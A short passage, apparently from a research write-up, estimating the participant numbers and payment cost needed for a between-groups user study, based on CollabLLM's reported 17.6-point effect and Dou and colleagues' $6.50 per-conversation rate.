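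A study that compares separate groups of people needs more participants. Each group would need about 125, roughly twice as many as in CollabLLM's study, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 17.6-point difference in that study. Dou and colleagues paid $6.50 per writing conversation, so paying 305 people for two conversations each would cost about $4,000.
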